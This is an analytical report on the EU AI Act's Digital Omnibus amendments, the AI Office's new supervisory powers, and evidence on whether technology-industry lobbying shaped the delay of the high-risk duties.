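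The Act had allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. Lawmakers also extended this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, subject to strict conditions. Model providers had complained in 2025 that discrimination was hard to measure in a model. A developer can't easily check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. The new permission makes this check somewhat easier but doesn't require developers to do it.

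The largest change expanded the role of the Commission's AI Office. The Commission already had exclusive responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. For example, the AI Office supervises a recruitment tool sold by the developer of its underlying model, while a national authority supervises a similar tool that an independent firm builds on another company's model. The AI Office also became responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts.

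The Commission had proposed to define the Office's powers over these systems later, in a separate measure, but the Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. Officials may enter a company's offices, copy its records, question its staff and seal its premises. They can also order a company to give them access to an AI system, make its commitments legally binding, and impose fines and daily penalties until it cooperates. For now they can use these powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

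The Commission estimated that the new work would require 53 full-time posts, more than the whole safety unit that supervises the most advanced models. It could fill 15 of them by moving people from elsewhere. Lawmakers added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the EU's annual budget negotiations. Without it, the Office may have to move people from supervising models to inspecting the products built on them.

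### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the date the Act had set two years earlier. The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August, though accounts differ on the exact day and the requests' legal form.

The form of a request determines what happens if a company doesn't answer. Under Article 91, the Commission can formally request documents and information from a model provider, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that fails to comply or gives misleading answers. These fines don't apply to informal letters, although a company that ignored one could expect a formal request to follow. Informal questions would fit the AI Office's stated plan to begin with technical discussions and keep its formal powers in reserve.

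The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn about their duties under Articles 53 and 55. If the chief executives had obtained the two-year pause they sought, those duties would not have applied to either company until August 2027.

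## Evidence that lobbying changed the outcome

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl believe the technology industry shaped much of the Digital Omnibus. They claim that companies had access to the people writing the law, that the text matches what the companies asked for, and that it matches because they asked.

Meeting records and attendance lists can prove that companies had access to officials, but a company can meet officials every week and get nothing. Proving that the law matches what companies asked for requires comparing the text with their requests, including the ones that failed. Even then, a law can match a request that no official ever read. Proving that lobbying changed the text is hardest, because it requires some reason to think that officials would have written something else without it. An internal email crediting a company's paper would help, as would drafts from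 before and after a meeting.

### Money and meetings

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, an increase of about a third. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) calculates the first figure by adding up the budgets that 651 companies and business associations declared in the EU's Transparency Register. Each declares a range, and the researchers generally used the lower end. The 2025 figure covers 733 groups, according to TechCentral.ie (2025), so part of the increase came from new entrants. The average budget grew by about 19%, before adjusting for inflation.

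Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that Meta declared €10 million in lobbying spending, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, the research organisation SOMO puts the 2025 total for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million.

These sums are approximate because the Register is voluntary and organisations report their own spending. In *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), published with Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl suspects widespread under-reporting. But when the two groups complained about suspicious entries from all industries in 2025, the resulting corrections added only €2.5 million and removed about €45 million. The budgets also cover lobbying on privacy, competition and online platforms, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI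 Act.

The best-known figures on access cover only meetings with members of the commissioners' cabinets, who are their personal advisers. Business groups had 69% of these meetings in 2025 and NGOs had 16%. Soares credited the figures to the two campaign groups, but they come from *Lobby contacts* (2026), by the news service Table.Media. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) reports that individual companies had 40% of the meetings and trade associations 29%, and that the NGOs' share had fallen from 22% in the previous term. The meetings covered all policy areas, not just AI, and Airbus was the most frequent corporate visitor.

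Companies and trade associations make up 47% of registered organisations and NGOs 27%, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). Per organisation, business groups therefore had about two and a half times as many of these meetings as NGOs, which is a large advantage but smaller than the raw shares of meetings suggest.

Other evidence comes from the preparation of the Omnibus, when the Commission held five "reality checks", workshops at which it asked practitioners how existing rules worked. LobbyControl counted 138 attendees, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. Soares reported that the organisers of one workshop polled participants on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". ECNL, a group that defends civil society's legal rights, objected in *AI Omnibus* that the Commission had not consulted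 the AI Act's advisory forum, because nobody had set it up yet. Anyone could answer the Commission's public call for evidence, but a written submission is a poor substitute for attending the workshops.

The companies clearly had privileged access, as they had during the drafting of the Code of Practice.

### The text comparison of January 2026

The Commission published the AI proposal alongside another that would loosen EU privacy law. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared both proposals with the industry's requests. They examined eight changes, three of them to the AI Act. For each, they described the Commission's new text and quoted lobby papers drawn from consultation responses, letters to governments and the German lobby register.

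The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes closely align with industry positions. The remaining change concerns fully automated decisions, such as refusing a loan. On that change, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that lobbying by insurers, rather than technology companies, had apparently been decisive. The two groups could easily have omitted this finding, so including it counts in their favour.

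Some matches are closer than others. In one close match, Google asked the Commission to let developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the Omnibus extended the permission to both, although lawmakers later restored the requirement that such use be strictly necessary. A weaker match concerns people's right to see the data a company holds about them. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that took "disproportionate effort", while the Commission proposed letting them refuse people who abused the right. Google's version would have let a company refuse an honest request because answering it took too much work.

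A larger weakness is that the researchers started with changes the Commission had proposed and looked for requests that matched them, so they left out requests that failed. In 2026 the employers' federation BusinessEurope published a list of almost 140 demands for deregulation, according to LobbyControl. With that many demands, nearly any loosening of the rules will match one.

A better test would list the industry's requests first and then count how many succeeded. The industry would score poorly on general-purpose models, because all its main requests there failed. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE called the package "largely an administrative clean-up". Meta told the Irish government that the package "falls significantly short". Lobbyists have a reason to understate what they have won, but the failure of these main requests is documented.

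### The duty to register exempt systems

One of the three changes to the AI Act shows both the strength and the limits of the comparison. The Act normally treats AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring as high-risk, but a provider may exempt its own system if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does only preparatory work. The provider must then register itself and the system in an EU database, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission's proposal to revise the EU's AI rules* explains.

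The Commission proposed deleting this duty. A provider would only have to document its assessment before selling the system, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications by language and declares the software exempt. Under the original rule, a journalist or a rejected applicant could find it in the public database and ask whether sorting was all it did. Under the proposal, the company would have kept its assessment in its own files, and outsiders would have had one fewer way to find out if the software was also quietly ranking applicants.

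Dot Europe, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, had asked for almost exactly this change. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for much more, including an end to all mandatory registration and to the databases themselves. The proposal is therefore in line with only Dot Europe's position, although Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe it as "completely in line" with both.

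Even the close match doesn't show that Dot Europe caused the deletion. Morrison Foerster considered the duty a disproportionate burden because the systems concerned pose no significant risk. A Commission official looking for paperwork to cut could have reached the same conclusion without reading any lobby paper. But the provider alone decides that its system is harmless, and the campaigners say lawmakers introduced registration to compensate for this. An official who knew that history had good reason to keep the registration duty. A Commission draft from before Dot Europe's submission would help settle the question.

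Parliament and Council restored the registration duty in their May 2026 deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026). If Dot Europe did cause the duty's deletion, it changed a proposal for less than six months and never changed the law. The January comparison is therefore evidence about what the Commission proposed, and using it to explain the final Regulation would require checking each change again.

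### What the companies replied

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and five associations to respond to the comparison. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond. Around the same time, several other firms and associations rejected claims by Corporate Europe Observatory, but they were responding to a separate report about social media.

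DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied that the campaigners were wrong to treat it as a voice for Big Tech. It has 120 corporate members and 43 national associations, from industries including manufacturing, healthcare and energy. Each member has one vote, and all corporate members pay the same fee. It said its work on the Omnibus mainly concerned the problems of businesses such as machinery and health technology companies.

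This is a fair objection to the title of the comparison, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*. If a machinery maker and Microsoft both want a later deadline, we can't tell from a match with DIGITALEUROPE's position which of them prevailed. But the reply concerns only whose requests these were, not whether the Commission granted them. Equal votes are also weak evidence of who drafts the association's papers, since a large company can afford to assign more staff to them.

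SOMO has criticised think tanks that take technology companies' money. One of them, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, rejected as false the idea that it would have reached different conclusions without its funders, and pointed out that it sometimes criticises them. SOMO replied that each think tank may sincerely believe its own analysis, but that companies choose to fund the ones that will mostly support them. Both can be right, because money can make one side of a debate much more prominent without changing anyone's mind. A study that looked only for changed opinions would miss that effect.

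In a note for competition authorities, the OECD secretariat similarly warned that undue influence on policy in general is hard to judge from outcomes alone. It also said that companies' participation can improve the evidence behind a law.

### Other explanations for the delay

The official explanation, that standards and national authorities were late, was true. Even without lobbying, the Commission would have faced an August 2026 deadline with much of the support for companies missing. The late standards also explain one of the closest matches between what industry requested and what became law, the December 2027 date implied by DIGITALEUROPE's estimates. The standards committee's forecast plus a year for companies to adapt gives the same date.

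The Commission had also decided to simplify EU law well beyond AI. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that criticised over-regulation and gave the AI Act as a key example. The Commission aimed to cut administrative burdens by 25%, and its omnibus laws on sustainability and defence preceded the digital one, as WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025) notes. A programme this broad would probably have reached the AI Act eventually even if no AI company had asked for changes.

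However, the Draghi report had some connection to the lobbying. SOMO found that Draghi had heard from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies but from only one consumer organisation. Less than two weeks after the report appeared, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI". LobbyControl says that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners.

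Some governments had called for a delay before the chief executives did, and Sweden's prime minister inspired the start-ups' letter. But companies also lobbied governments. Dot Europe wrote to the Danish government about the use of sensitive data in AI development, and Google sent its proposals on privacy law to the German government.

Pressure from the United States may also help explain the outcome. Kroet reported that in the summer of 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules harmed American companies. Such threats may have affected the enforcement of another EU law. According to LobbyControl, Commission President von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone a €1 billion fine on Google under EU competition rules for digital platforms, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. American pressure also overlaps with lobbying, because Meta's Joel Kaplan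 had said in February 2025 that the company would seek Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it.

The timing of the proposal is only weak evidence that the Commission suddenly gave in to pressure. At the end of October 2025 the Commission was still saying that it was not considering a pause, and three weeks later it proposed one. But the draft had leaked by the first week of November, so officials were probably already working on the delay when the Commission denied considering it.

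### Why the high-risk duties moved and the model duties did not

The companies asked for both sets of duties to be delayed, but only one set was, which is a more useful clue. Each explanation alone would lead us to expect a different outcome.

| Main cause | Expected for high-risk systems | Expected for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and authorities were late | Delay | No delay, because the Code existed |
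| Companies got what they asked for | Delay | Delay or weaker duties |
| The Commission wanted simpler rules | Some relief | Some relief |
| Governments wanted a delay | Delay | Possibly a delay; Sweden's complaint was about missing standards |
| The US threatened tariffs | No particular reason for a delay | Delay or weaker duties, since most leading developers are American |
| What happened | Delay | No delay, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged |

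The result best fits the explanation that standards and authorities were not ready in time. It counts against the simplest version of the lobbying theory, in which the biggest spenders get what they want, because Meta declared the largest budget of any company and did not get its main request. It also counts against American pressure as the main reason for choosing to delay the high-risk rules, because those rules affect European banks, employers and manufacturers at least as much as they affect OpenAI or Google.

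The comparison is far from controlled, though, because the two sets of duties differed in other ways. The model duties were already in force, which made them harder to delay. Developers had also won concessions earlier, when the Code's drafters dropped the check on third-party datasets and moved discrimination off the list of specified risks. Those concessions may have given some developers less reason to seek a delay in 2026.

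The evidence is also consistent with a subtler theory, that companies may succeed when they have a good argument and many allies. The high-risk delay had both, while only a few companies build the most advanced models. On this theory, the late standards gave lobbyists an opportunity, and lobbying determined how the Commission responded. The Commission could have relied on interim guidance instead, or required systems sold during the delay to comply later. The late standards explain why it had to act before August 2026, but they don't fully explain why companies got the longest delay on offer and no final deadline for most products already on the market.

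The best evidence that lobbying changed the law concerns machinery, the only sector that left the Act's main framework. Late standards could justify giving machine makers more time, as they did for the other 11 sectors, but not removing them from the framework. Caroli also reports that most governments were unsympathetic before Chancellor Merz intervened, a sequence of events that the January comparison lacks. The change helped manufacturers who had a head of government on their side, but not companies that wanted relief from the duties on general-purpose models.
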